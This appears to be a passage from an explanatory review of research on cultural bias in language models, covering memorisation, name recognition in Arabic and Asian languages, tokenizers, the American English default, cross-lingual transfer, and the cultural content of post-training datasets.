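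Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Memorised items appeared in 42 percent of food answers for Mexico and in none for Trinidad and Tobago. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items.

Li and colleagues also asked 257 people born in eight of the countries which items were emblematic of their culture. Their answers matched MEMOED's results fairly well for clothing (F1 score of 0.85) and less well for food (0.67). In some of the mismatches, MEMOED had found a real association. For example, it linked business suits to Japan, where many people wear them, although people wouldn't call them a Japanese tradition.

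All of this evidence comes from English prompts and one model with 7 billion parameters. A partial repeat with a later version of the model, which tested the main correlation on ten cultures, gave similar results, but the two versions share much of their training data. The method finds documents that could explain an answer, but proving that they caused it would require retraining the model without them.

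### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

The 300 continuations show what OLMo-7B tends to generate about a culture, but the model may have stored more than that. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. It counted as known only if the model could also give it in answer to ordinary questions, in different wordings and in both directions. For a festival, for example, a model would have to name the town that holds it and also name the festival when asked about the town.

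GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but these and similar models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without first reasoning through the question. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show that a fact's popularity had little effect on whether it was stored but greatly affected recall.

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled directly | Stored facts recalled with reasoning |
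|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

A model's failure to mention a local custom can therefore have different causes. A small model may well never have stored the custom, since the smallest model in the study failed to store 85 percent of the facts. A leading model may have stored it but fail to recall it when the question is worded very differently from the original text, and extra reasoning can recover some of these facts. However, Calderon and colleagues tested only facts that Wikipedia covers. The unwritten rules for guests at a village wedding may have no page, and if they are also missing from the training data, reasoning cannot retrieve them.

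Frequent text can also teach a model the wrong association. Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, asked models in Russian and Ukrainian where dishes from the former Soviet Union originated. The models too often named countries linked to the language of the question. This may be because dishes in the pretraining data often appeared near the names of countries they did not come from, and some text mixed Russian and Ukrainian. A dish can be common in Russian writing because people cook it all over the region, and a model that relies on these co-occurrences will tend to call it Russian.

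### When a common word is harder to recognise

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that in Arabic, models do not do best on the names they have encountered most, so frequency is not the only factor. They built CAMeL-2, a collection of 58,086 names of dishes, places, people, sports clubs and other entities, nearly all from Arab or Western culture, each in both Arabic and English. They inserted the names into passages based on real social media posts and asked models to extract them. Because the answer is always in the passage, the task tests whether a model recognises a name, not whether it remembers facts about it.

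The table gives some results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024. A positive gap means the model did better on Western names.

| Type of name | Arab names, Arabic text | Western names, Arabic text | Gap in Arabic | Gap in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7% | 95.6% | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| Women's first names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 14.0 | −0.7 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 10.4 | 3.3 |
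| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Beverages | 82.7% | 78.2% | −4.5 | −1.4 |

For locations, the gap was about 15 points in Arabic but only 1 in English, even with the same places and passages. The model could therefore recognise the Arab places, at least in English spelling. The gap did not appear for beverages, where the model did slightly better on Arab items than on Western ones.

Naous and Xu then compared accuracy with how often each name appears in mC4, a large public web corpus, because the models' developers had not released their training data. Accuracy was highest for names that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was often low for names that appear fewer than ten times, and it also dropped for names that appear more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

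Many of these very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube*, the name of a dish that cooks turn upside down to serve, also means "flipped", so a high count for the word includes many sentences that have nothing to do with food. In one example, a model extracted *makloube* from an English passage but missed it in the Arabic version. It extracted lasagna in both languages, and the Arabic word for lasagna is a loanword with only one meaning.

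Place names allow a wider test because some Arab towns are named after everyday Arabic words, while others have names from older local languages. Among the most frequent locations, most models scored close to 90 percent on names with a single meaning, but even models with 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 percent on names with a second meaning. Llama 3.3 did best on places in the Comoros, where the names come from Comorian.

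English has fewer such collisions, partly because it capitalises names. Naous and Xu measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of a word's uses as a noun, verb, adjective or other part of speech. A word that is always a noun has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally often a noun and an adjective has 1 bit. Common first names averaged 0.80 bits in Arabic and 0.10 in English, or 0.27 in English once the researchers ignored capital letters. Capitals thus account for part of the difference, but Arabic names would still be more ambiguous without them.

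A second source of confusion is a shared script. Farsi, Urdu and several other languages use Arabic letters, so a multilingual model may learn that the same string is a town in one language and a common noun in another. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, for instance, is also a Farsi word for weight. The more often an Arab place or dish name appeared in these other languages, the worse the models did on it. The effect was weaker for first names, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of the same ones.

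### The Cultural Bias Score

CAMeL-2 also tests which names a model would choose itself. It takes a sentence that makes sense only with an Arab name, such as one about visiting an Arab city, leaves the name blank, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to an Arab and a Western name. The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the Western name is more probable. A model that responded properly to the context would score close to 0.

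Scores were lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, falling to between 15 and 30 percent for personal names and locations. The models did poorly in both languages on food and drink.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages. CBS was mostly between 30 and 40 percent in those languages but between 40 and 70 percent in English, the reverse of the Arabic result. When models extracted names from a passage, the gaps between cultures were again mostly larger in the local language, but they usually favoured local names. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, did 19 points better on Japanese names than on Western ones in Japanese text. In Vietnamese, however, Llama and Qwen did about 14 points better on Western names. In Chinese, which also has no capital letters, no model had a gap of more than 3 points. Double meanings and missing capitals are therefore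 a good explanation for the results on Arabic place names, but they do not explain Western bias in general.

When a name has several tokens, the researchers multiply the tokens' probabilities, so CBS depends partly on how common the name is in any context. *Camellia* can be used to check this because it also includes neutral sentences that suit names from any culture, such as a plan to eat a certain dish today. Scores in these sentences were only slightly higher than in sentences that called for a local name, so mentioning Korea or India barely changed the models' preferences. This suggests that a large part of the score reflects how familiar the names are in general.

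### What the tokenizer adds

Very common words become single tokens because a tokenizer usually builds its vocabulary by merging the letter sequences that occur most often in its training text. Text then takes fewer tokens and less computation to process. But if *makloube* is one token, the model starts from the same internal representation whether the word means a dish or "flipped", and only the surrounding text can distinguish the two meanings. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on place names that formed a single token, especially those with a second meaning, and better on names split into several tokens.

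A larger vocabulary creates more single-token words. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on names of this kind, and models with very large ones were less accurate. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which has 93,000 Arabic tokens. ARBERT was trained only on Arabic, so foreign text in the same script cannot be the whole explanation.

Too small a vocabulary may also do harm. In *Camellia*, Naous and colleagues compared Llama with Qwen and found that the model whose tokenizer had more tokens in a language's script usually had the lower CBS. Qwen did better in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and Llama in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. However, a tokenizer with many Korean tokens was probably trained on a lot of Korean text, and the model may have been too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data. The Arabic result has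 a similar weakness, since models with different vocabularies differ in many other ways, and single-token words are by definition the frequent ones.

*TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, gives some independent support. It reports that some tokenizers with large vocabularies handled small changes to a text poorly, while a model that reads text byte by byte, with no conventional vocabulary, was more consistent. Colloquial wording also made factual questions harder for models to answer, and the researchers concluded that tokenization was only part of the reason. A person who asks about a local custom in everyday speech may therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks in textbook prose.

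### How American English becomes the default

Arabic and English differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of frequency. The effect is easier to isolate between two varieties of one language, because many words differ only in spelling. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and traced them from training data to model answers.

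American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora examined. American spellings averaged 73 percent of the uses of each pair in Wikipedia and 87 percent in a widely used collection of books. American vocabulary was also more common, but by a smaller margin. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76 percent of the matching words were American.

Tokenizers mostly split British forms into more pieces than American ones. GPT-4o's tokenizer used an average of 2.65 tokens for American spellings and 2.77 for British ones. The gap was wider for vocabulary, with 2.21 tokens for American words and 2.57 for British ones, although some of that may reflect longer words. A developer's location made little difference. StableLM 2, a British model, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4 does because it reuses an American tokenizer.

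Longer token sequences do not fully explain the models' preference. Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and kept those with the same number of tokens in both versions. They measured the average loss per token in five base models and their post-trained counterparts. The British version was less predictable for all ten models.

To study finished answers, the researchers needed a way to classify text that contains none of the listed words. Their method, DIALIGN, looks up phrases of two to five words in American and British books and scores each phrase g as

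LR(g) = log₂(frequency in American books / frequency in British books).

A phrase that is four times as common in American books scores 2, and one that is four times as common in British books scores −2. DIALIGN gives more weight to phrases with a clear regional difference and labels the text American or British according to which side has more evidence. It identified the right variety for 93 percent of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC.

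Ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, then wrote 50-word answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt specified no variety of English, between 66 and 79 percent of the answers counted as American. Asking for British English lowered the American share much more for some models than for others. On conversational questions, it fell from 77 to 35 percent for GPT-4o but only from 73 to 67 percent for StableLM 2, which is far smaller and probably worse at following instructions.

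Frequency would explain why the same preference appears at every stage, but Nayeem and Rafiei did not test this explanation by training a model on balanced data. The preference also affects people outside Britain, since schools and governments in countries such as India and Nigeria have long used British conventions. People there also use their own words and expressions, which appear in neither column of the list. Nigerian English could therefore be at a greater disadvantage than British English.

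## What one language changes in another inside the same model

Developers train one set of weights on dozens of languages partly because few languages have enough text to train a good model alone. Because the languages share weights, training on one can change the model's answers in another.

Two questions from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) show how sharing between languages can help or harm. The percentage of the human body that is water is the same everywhere, so a model that learned it from English text should be able to state it in Korean. But the emergency telephone number varies by country, and a model that answered 911 in Korean would be giving an American answer to someone who probably needs a different one. Researchers call the two outcomes positive transfer and negative transfer (or interference), terms borrowed from the study of second-language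 learning. *I play of the cello* (2026) explains that a person's first language can help with the second, which is positive transfer, or cause unidiomatic sentences in it, which is negative transfer.

### How much knowledge crosses between languages

Transfer is hard to measure in an ordinary corpus, because a fact that a model gives in Arabic may have come from an Arabic page and not an English one. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added paraphrases of each fact to the pretraining text of bilingual models. A fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the researchers used all 16 combinations. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted the equation

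accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B, α is a constant and ε is the error. β_A is the gain in accuracy from each appearance in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from each appearance in the other language. The transfer score from B to A is 100 × β_B / β_A, averaged over both directions. At 100 percent, an Arabic sentence would teach the model as much for an English question as an English sentence does. At 1 percent, it would take about 100 Arabic sentences to match one English sentence.

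| Languages | Weights in the model | Score after ordinary pretraining | Score with word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

Replacing random words in the training documents with their translations barely helped, bringing the English–Arabic score to 2.2 percent. Training the model to represent matching passages in similar ways raised it to 2.5 percent.

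To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two identical copies of English, each with its own set of tokens. The score was −2.6 percent, which amounts to no transfer. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts apart, even without differences in grammar or subject matter. When each pair of matching tokens shared half of the numbers that represent them, the score rose to 82.7 percent.

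This finding led to the remedy in the last column of the table, which replaces each Arabic or Russian word with the tokens of an English counterpart but keeps the original word order and grammar. The meanings have to match, since shuffling the dictionary lowered the English–Arabic score to 3.0 percent. The method needs about 30 percent more tokens for the same Arabic text. Gaber and colleagues did not test it on cultural content, where it could cause problems because the dictionary ignores context. For example, *makloube* would get the same English counterpart whether it meant the dish or "flipped".

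These low scores suggest that a Moroccan custom described only in Arabic would contribute little to an English answer. Likewise, facts about American gift registries that appear only in English would seldom reach Arabic answers. But the experiment used simple facts and fairly small models without post-training, so the scores may not apply to leading assistants.

An experiment with real facts also found little transfer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a small English model on Persian text. They chose 500 facts, 114 of them about subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. In the strictest condition, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects, so any fact the model still gave in Persian should have come from English. Most facts did not transfer, and those about Persian subjects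 did worst because English text rarely mentions them. Facts about the few Persian subjects that are common in English transferred moderately well. English text is therefore a poor substitute for local text on the subjects where local knowledge matters most.

Transfer seems to work better between languages that share a script. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), factual accuracy in Ukrainian rose almost in step with accuracy in Russian from early in training. This fits the finding about tokens, since Russian and Ukrainian share many of them. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found weaker transfer for Japanese and Mandarin than for English, Spanish and French. It also found that knowledge often transferred less well from English to Japanese than the other way around.

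Cultural closeness may matter less than linguistic similarity in how training on one language affects another. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one language at a time. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised the F1 score in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, although Korea and China share a Confucian heritage. The differences are small, but they give no sign that the model links neighbouring cultures when their languages are dissimilar.

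### How a second language moves English concepts

Even if few facts transfer between languages, training on a second language might change a model's associations with English words. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. It then uses the surrounding text to update the list in a series of steps, called layers. The updated lists are called contextual states. Words with related meanings tend to have similar lists, so a model trained on English and Chinese might have more similar lists for "wedding dress" and "red" than an English-only model does.

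*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested for such changes with 40 models that had 310 million weights each and shared the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German). The training text came from matched collections that included conversations with children, children's books and subtitles.

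The numbers from two separately trained models are not directly comparable, much as two maps of a city are hard to compare if north points in different directions. The researchers therefore rotated one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. If the rows of X^a and X^b hold the two models' numbers for these words, the best rotation is

W* = arg min ‖X^a W − X^b‖_F, subject to WᵀW = I.

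The expression between the bars measures the total mismatch. The condition on W allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so the distances between words within each model stay the same.

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared the models on 1,000 other English concepts from areas such as family, religion, food and clothing. They used 50 contrasts, including white versus red, rice versus bread and individualism versus collectivism. For each contrast they drew a line from one word to the other and measured where every concept fell along it. The axis projection disagreement for contrast i is

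D_i = (1/|C|) Σ |⟨x_w^a, u_i^a⟩ − ⟨x_w^b, u_i^b⟩|.

The sum runs over every concept w in the set C. x_w is the concept's representation after the rotation, and u_i is the contrast direction in each model. The angle brackets give the concept's position along that direction. If "wedding dress" were at 0.2 on the white–red line in one model and 0.9 in the other, it would add 0.7 to the sum.

Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random values. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted this disagreement, which averaged 2.26 in the shorter English-only runs and 3.20 in the longer ones. The table gives the median remainder across the eight languages. Each training step covers about 33,000 tokens.

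| What the two models have in common | English steps (English-only / bilingual) | Total steps (English-only / bilingual) | Extra disagreement | As a share of ordinary disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same English documents | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.53 | 17% |
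| Total training, different English documents | 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | 0.32 | 10% |

The second language thus had a consistent effect, but a small one compared with chance. The models in each comparison also differ in one other way. When both train on the same amount of English, the bilingual model trains for twice as long, and when their total training is equal, it gets half as much English. Together, the four results make it unlikely that either difference explains the whole effect, but they don't completely isolate the role of the second language.

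The effect hardly appeared in the embeddings and was largest in the middle layers, so the models diverged mostly as they processed words in context. The same concept could shift towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual model only once per condition, so they can't tell whether a particular shift reflects the language or chance.

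The effect extends beyond cultural concepts. On 100 common physical terms, such as parts of the body, the average extra disagreement was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. Learning another language seems to change how a model represents English vocabulary in general. The researchers examined only internal representations, so it is unknown whether a bilingual model would describe a wedding dress differently.

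### Early studies of values and moral judgments

Researchers were looking for cultural differences inside multilingual models before chat assistants were common, when the models mostly filled in missing words. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) turned questions from Hofstede's survey and the World Values Survey into statements with a gap. In one, the gap could be filled with "important" or "unimportant" to describe having enough time for personal or home life. They translated the statements into 13 languages, each standing for one country, and compared the probabilities that three models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) gave the two words.

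The models gave different answers in different languages. On the World Values Survey questions, between 42 and 51 percent of country pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But these differences did not match those between real populations, and no correlation with either survey was statistically significant. The test was weak, since with only 13 countries a correlation must be just over 0.55 to be significant, but the highest was 0.50 and many were close to zero or negative. The three models also often disagreed with one another, even though two had similar designs and had both been trained on Wikipedia. A model's answers can therefore vary by language without reflecting the values of that language's speakers.

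In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) asked whether English moral judgments override those of other languages. They compared XLM-R, a multilingual model, with single-language models for Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I smile?", found the direction in each model's representations that best separated good actions from bad ones, and scored phrases by their position along it.

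The correlation between German and English scores was 0.95 in the multilingual model, up from 0.89 in the separate models. For Chinese it rose from 0.91 to 0.94, but for Arabic it stayed at 0.86 and for Czech it fell from 0.92 to 0.90. An existing version of XLM-R trained on translated sentence pairs showed much higher correlations between all the languages. Hämmerl and colleagues concluded that this training had more or less removed the cultural differences. But the differences in the other models did not match human answers to a moral questionnaire either, so it is unclear how much real cultural knowledge the training could have removed.

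Some of the interference came from words that are spelled alike in two languages. XLM-R scored the German phrase *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") at 0.65, on a scale where 1 is very good, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift." The German-only model scored it −0.61. The Arabic names in CAMeL-2 that are also Farsi words caused similar confusion.

The values a model expresses in one language can also change when it trains further in another. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned the multilingual model mT5 on Wikipedia text, Bible or Quran passages in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, or on English news. They then repeated Arora and colleagues' questions in the 13 languages. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 sentences changed between 7 and 43 percent of the answers.

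These changes probably reflect unstable answers rather than Korean or Russian values spreading into German. On average, only 14 percent of the changes occurred with just one fine-tuning language, and an answer that changes whichever language the model trains on was probably unstable to begin with. Choenni and colleagues also traced each change to the training sentences that had influenced it most. When two fine-tuning languages caused the same change, fewer than 5 percent of these sentences were translations of each other, so their content was probably not the main cause.

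Answers differed more across the 13 languages after training on all four languages together than after training on one. The similarities between the languages' answers also matched the similarities between real countries more closely. Multilingual training does not always make a model's values more uniform, although agreement with the surveys remained low throughout.

### Whether culture has its own neurons

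If a model stored culture separately from language, developers might be able to correct one without damaging the other. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, claim that much cultural information is separable in this way. They fed four open models text from six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) and recorded which neurons, the small units within each layer, were active. For each neuron, they calculated the share of each culture's tokens that activated it, rescaled these shares to add up to 1, and measured their entropy, which is 0 if only one culture activates the neuron and highest if all six activate it equally. They counted the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons, and found language neurons in the same way using Wikipedia in the six languages. On average, 56.7 percent of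 a model's culture neurons were not also language neurons, and the researchers called these "pure" culture neurons.

Namazifard and Galke tested what the neurons do by setting their activity to zero and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Switching off one culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts but had little effect on its predictions for the other five. The pure neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the damage. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect, so the method does find neurons that matter for particular texts.

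But the interventions don't show that these neurons encode culture. Each culture in the study corresponds to one language, and its texts include proverbs, poetry, dialect, slang and survey statements, whereas the language neurons were identified from encyclopedia articles. A neuron that responds to informal Danish but rarely to the Danish of Wikipedia could therefore count as a pure culture neuron. So could one that narrowly missed the 1 percent cutoff for language. The researchers measured the damage only on the cultural texts, not on ordinary Danish prose.

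A stronger test would compare English text about Danish customs with Danish text about physics. If the neurons held Danish culture, switching them off should make the model worse at predicting the text about customs but not the text about physics. Asking the model questions would also help, because higher perplexity on Danish proverbs doesn't show that it can no longer describe a custom or would give different advice. The evidence so far supports the existence of specialised neurons, but not of a part of the model that developers could edit to change only its culture.

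### When better transfer removes local answers

Because so little knowledge transfers between languages on its own, developers use methods that push a model to treat languages alike. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment, which is unrelated to agreement with a population's values. To measure its drawbacks, Han and colleagues applied four of these methods to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025, and tested the model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

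Han and colleagues measured two changes in accuracy relative to the original model. Transfer is the change on academic questions that have the same answer everywhere. Localization is the change on questions about everyday life from the cultural benchmark BLEnD. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language. A method that raises accuracy on the academic questions but lowers it on the BLEnD questions has improved general knowledge while making local answers less accurate.

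All four methods improved transfer between languages but lowered scores on local questions. Making the representations of translated sentences more similar in a middle layer produced the largest average gain in transfer, 2.3 percentage points. Training the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question over a translation of that answer improved transfer by 1.9 points but caused the largest loss on local questions, 3.4 points. Plain instruction tuning improved transfer by 0.9 points and caused the smallest loss. The last two methods used the same 6,000 English exchanges, machine-translated into the six languages, so the content of the examples cannot explain the difference between them.

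Han and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models chose. About 40 percent of the BLEnD questions included an option associated with the United States or Britain. After each of the three training methods, the model chose that option more often when the question was in a language other than English. This supports the idea that the methods partly work by drawing other languages towards English.

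These are small changes in one model, and the local score uses language as a proxy for country. For Spanish, the researchers counted only Spain's answers as correct, so an answer that suited Mexico would lower the score. The loss still matters because a developer who looked only at general-knowledge tests would miss it and conclude that all four methods had improved the model.

Han and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, a technique known as steering. Steering recovered these answers best in layer 28 of 48, while pushing the model towards English helped general knowledge most in layer 20, so the two goals may not always conflict. Steering never reduced the trained models' preference for American and British options to its original level, and they conclude that some cultural knowledge was lost permanently. That conclusion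 may be too strong, because a model can store a fact that one method fails to retrieve.

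## How much cultural content survives the later stages of training

The web pages used in pretraining include recipes, family blogs and local news. Post-training uses far fewer examples, many of them about mathematics or code, but these examples strongly influence how the finished assistant answers. If few of them involve culture, the model gets little practice in using what it learned about culture earlier. Sahu and colleagues call this narrowing the "culture funnel" and looked for it by measuring the cultural content of public datasets from each stage of training.

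### Counting cultural content at each stage

The researchers used Command A, a Cohere language model, to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, the user's aim, any place the content depended on, and type of culture. The types were the four framings from the first section (knowledge, preference, dynamics and bias), "general culture" for looser references, and "no culture". A question about what gift to take to a wedding in Egypt counted as dynamics, the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees as general culture, and a request for information about Mount Everest as no culture.

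| Dataset | Use | Samples labelled | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1.51 million | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 2.91 million | 23.9% |

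The first four rows show a large drop in cultural share after pretraining, but not a steady decline, because UltraFeedback's share is about one and a half times Dolci's. UltraFeedback has fewer cultural samples only because it is a much smaller dataset. Sahu and colleagues' August 2026 summary nevertheless describes a consistent narrowing along the training pipeline.

Post-training data can also be rich in cultural content. Aya and PRISM, which multilingual communities helped write, are 68 and 50 percent cultural, though both datasets are small. ShareLM is a fairer comparison for Dolci than web pages are, because it consists of real user requests. About a quarter of those requests were cultural, roughly twice Dolci's share.

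### Separating subject mix from loss within subjects

Part of the drop in cultural share comes from a shift toward mathematics, which makes up less than 0.1 percent of the CulturaX sample, 42 percent of Dolci and 89 percent of OpenThoughts. But the cultural share also falls within individual subjects, as these examples show.

| Subject | CulturaX | Dolci | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
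| Social sciences | 87.3% | 39.5% | 32.2% |
| General, including recipes and lifestyle blogs | 74.2% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Law | 58.4% | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Finance | 50.9% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
| Medicine | 30.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 18.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

Sahu and colleagues did not calculate how much each cause contributes, but their figures make it possible. The adjusted cultural share is

Σ_d w_d r_d,

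where w_d is the weight of subject d in one dataset and r_d is the cultural share within that subject in another. With CulturaX's weights and Dolci's shares, the result is 26 percent. Dolci would therefore still fall 39 points short of CulturaX if it covered the same subjects in the same proportions. By this calculation, most of the 53-point gap lies within subjects.

The reverse calculation applies Dolci's subject weights to CulturaX's cultural shares and gives 35 percent. It attributes only 23 points to differences within subjects and 30 to the subject mix. This result depends heavily on 606 mathematical web pages, whose cultural share receives 42 percent of the weight. Neither calculation is uniquely correct, but both leave a substantial gap within subjects. Even without its mathematics and code, Dolci would be only 21 percent cultural.

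The same adjustment removes the oddity in the first table. With CulturaX's subject mix, UltraFeedback would be 23 percent cultural, slightly below Dolci's 26 percent. OpenThoughts has too few samples outside mathematics and science for a useful estimate, with only 15 on law, for instance.

### What the cultural shares leave out

Some of the gap within each subject may come from comparing different kinds of text. Command A processed whole web documents of up to 5,000 tokens, but only the user's side of the post-training data. A web page about mortgages probably mentions a country, a currency or a bank, whereas a prompt about how mortgages work may mention none.

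Sahu and colleagues reasonably assume that a good answer to a cultural prompt will also be cultural, but culture can also enter through the answer alone. For example, a request for a wedding speech might name no country, and the answer might still mention bridesmaids, a best man and a champagne toast. The audit would count this example as having no cultural content, although it could teach the model to treat one kind of wedding as normal.

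The labels are also uncertain, since the human annotators often disagreed about what was cultural. Command A's agreement with their majority label (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. These checks covered 100 Aya prompts per language and no web pages. In another check, Command A gave all the NormAd samples the expected label, but its instructions contained a worked example from NormAd.

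Translation requests inflate the count of cultural samples in post-training data. Command A labelled 95 percent of these requests as cultural, often simply because they involved two languages. They make up 28 percent of all the cultural samples in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined. Such errors could easily explain the difference between 12 and 18 percent, but hardly the difference between 65 and 0.8 percent.

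The four main datasets don't form the pipeline of any one model. A developer who followed CulturaX with Aya would see no fall in the cultural share. The researchers left code and tool use out of their Dolci sample, so the full dataset's cultural share is probably below 12 percent. The audit is good evidence that several popular post-training datasets contain little explicit culture. Researchers have to test the model itself to find out what happens to its knowledge or behaviour.

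### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time, from largest to smallest, starting with English. The cultural share soon levelled off, while the number of different places in the cultural samples kept rising. Adding Amharic, for example, brings in Ethiopia, which accounts for 73 percent of the places identified in CulturaX's Amharic cultural samples. Translation without adaptation doesn't add new places, because a problem about Ohio keeps that setting when it is translated.

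Countries that share a language are not represented equally. In Portuguese, 74 percent of the places were in Brazil and 11 percent in Portugal. In Spanish, Spain had 32 percent, compared with 13 percent each for Mexico and Argentina. In Arabic, Egypt led with 19 percent, and Morocco had 6 percent.

India was the most frequent place in both CulturaX and Dolci. Only one African, one South American and one North American country were among CulturaX's 50 most frequent places. The sampling probably exaggerates this pattern. The researchers took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which favours regions with many written languages, such as India and Europe, over Latin America, where most countries share two. A developer who used CulturaX in its natural proportions would get a different mix of places.

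### Training with cultural labels

If post-training data contains some cultural content but the model makes little use of it, pointing that content out to the model might help. Sahu and colleagues tested this with Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages, which produced 3.1 million samples, 15 percent of them cultural.

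In one experiment, the researchers trained the finished version of Tiny Aya further on the cultural samples alone. In the other, they trained the pretrained version on all the samples, with or without the labels from the audit. They put these labels, called markers, at the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. They then removed all the markers from half the prompts, and a random selection of markers from each sample, so the model learned to write the markers itself. When asked about a gift for an Egyptian wedding, for example, it might first note the place and the type of culture, and then answer.

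The table shows accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points. NormAd tests etiquette, BLEnD everyday knowledge and BBQ stereotypes.

| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural samples | Pretrained model after all samples | Change with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| BBQ | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
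| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

Training on the cultural samples alone produced almost no gains and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. Selecting these samples added no new information about any culture, since they all came from translated English prompts. It is less clear that the cultural focus caused the drop in mathematics, because the researchers did not compare this training with further training on a random subset of the same size.

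Scores with markers were much higher on NormAd and BBQ but slightly lower on BLEnD, which the August summary leaves out. This is probably because markers prompt the model to consider the context, which helps it judge a situation but can't supply a missing fact. Even with markers, the BBQ score of 47.3 was far below the finished model's 67.0.

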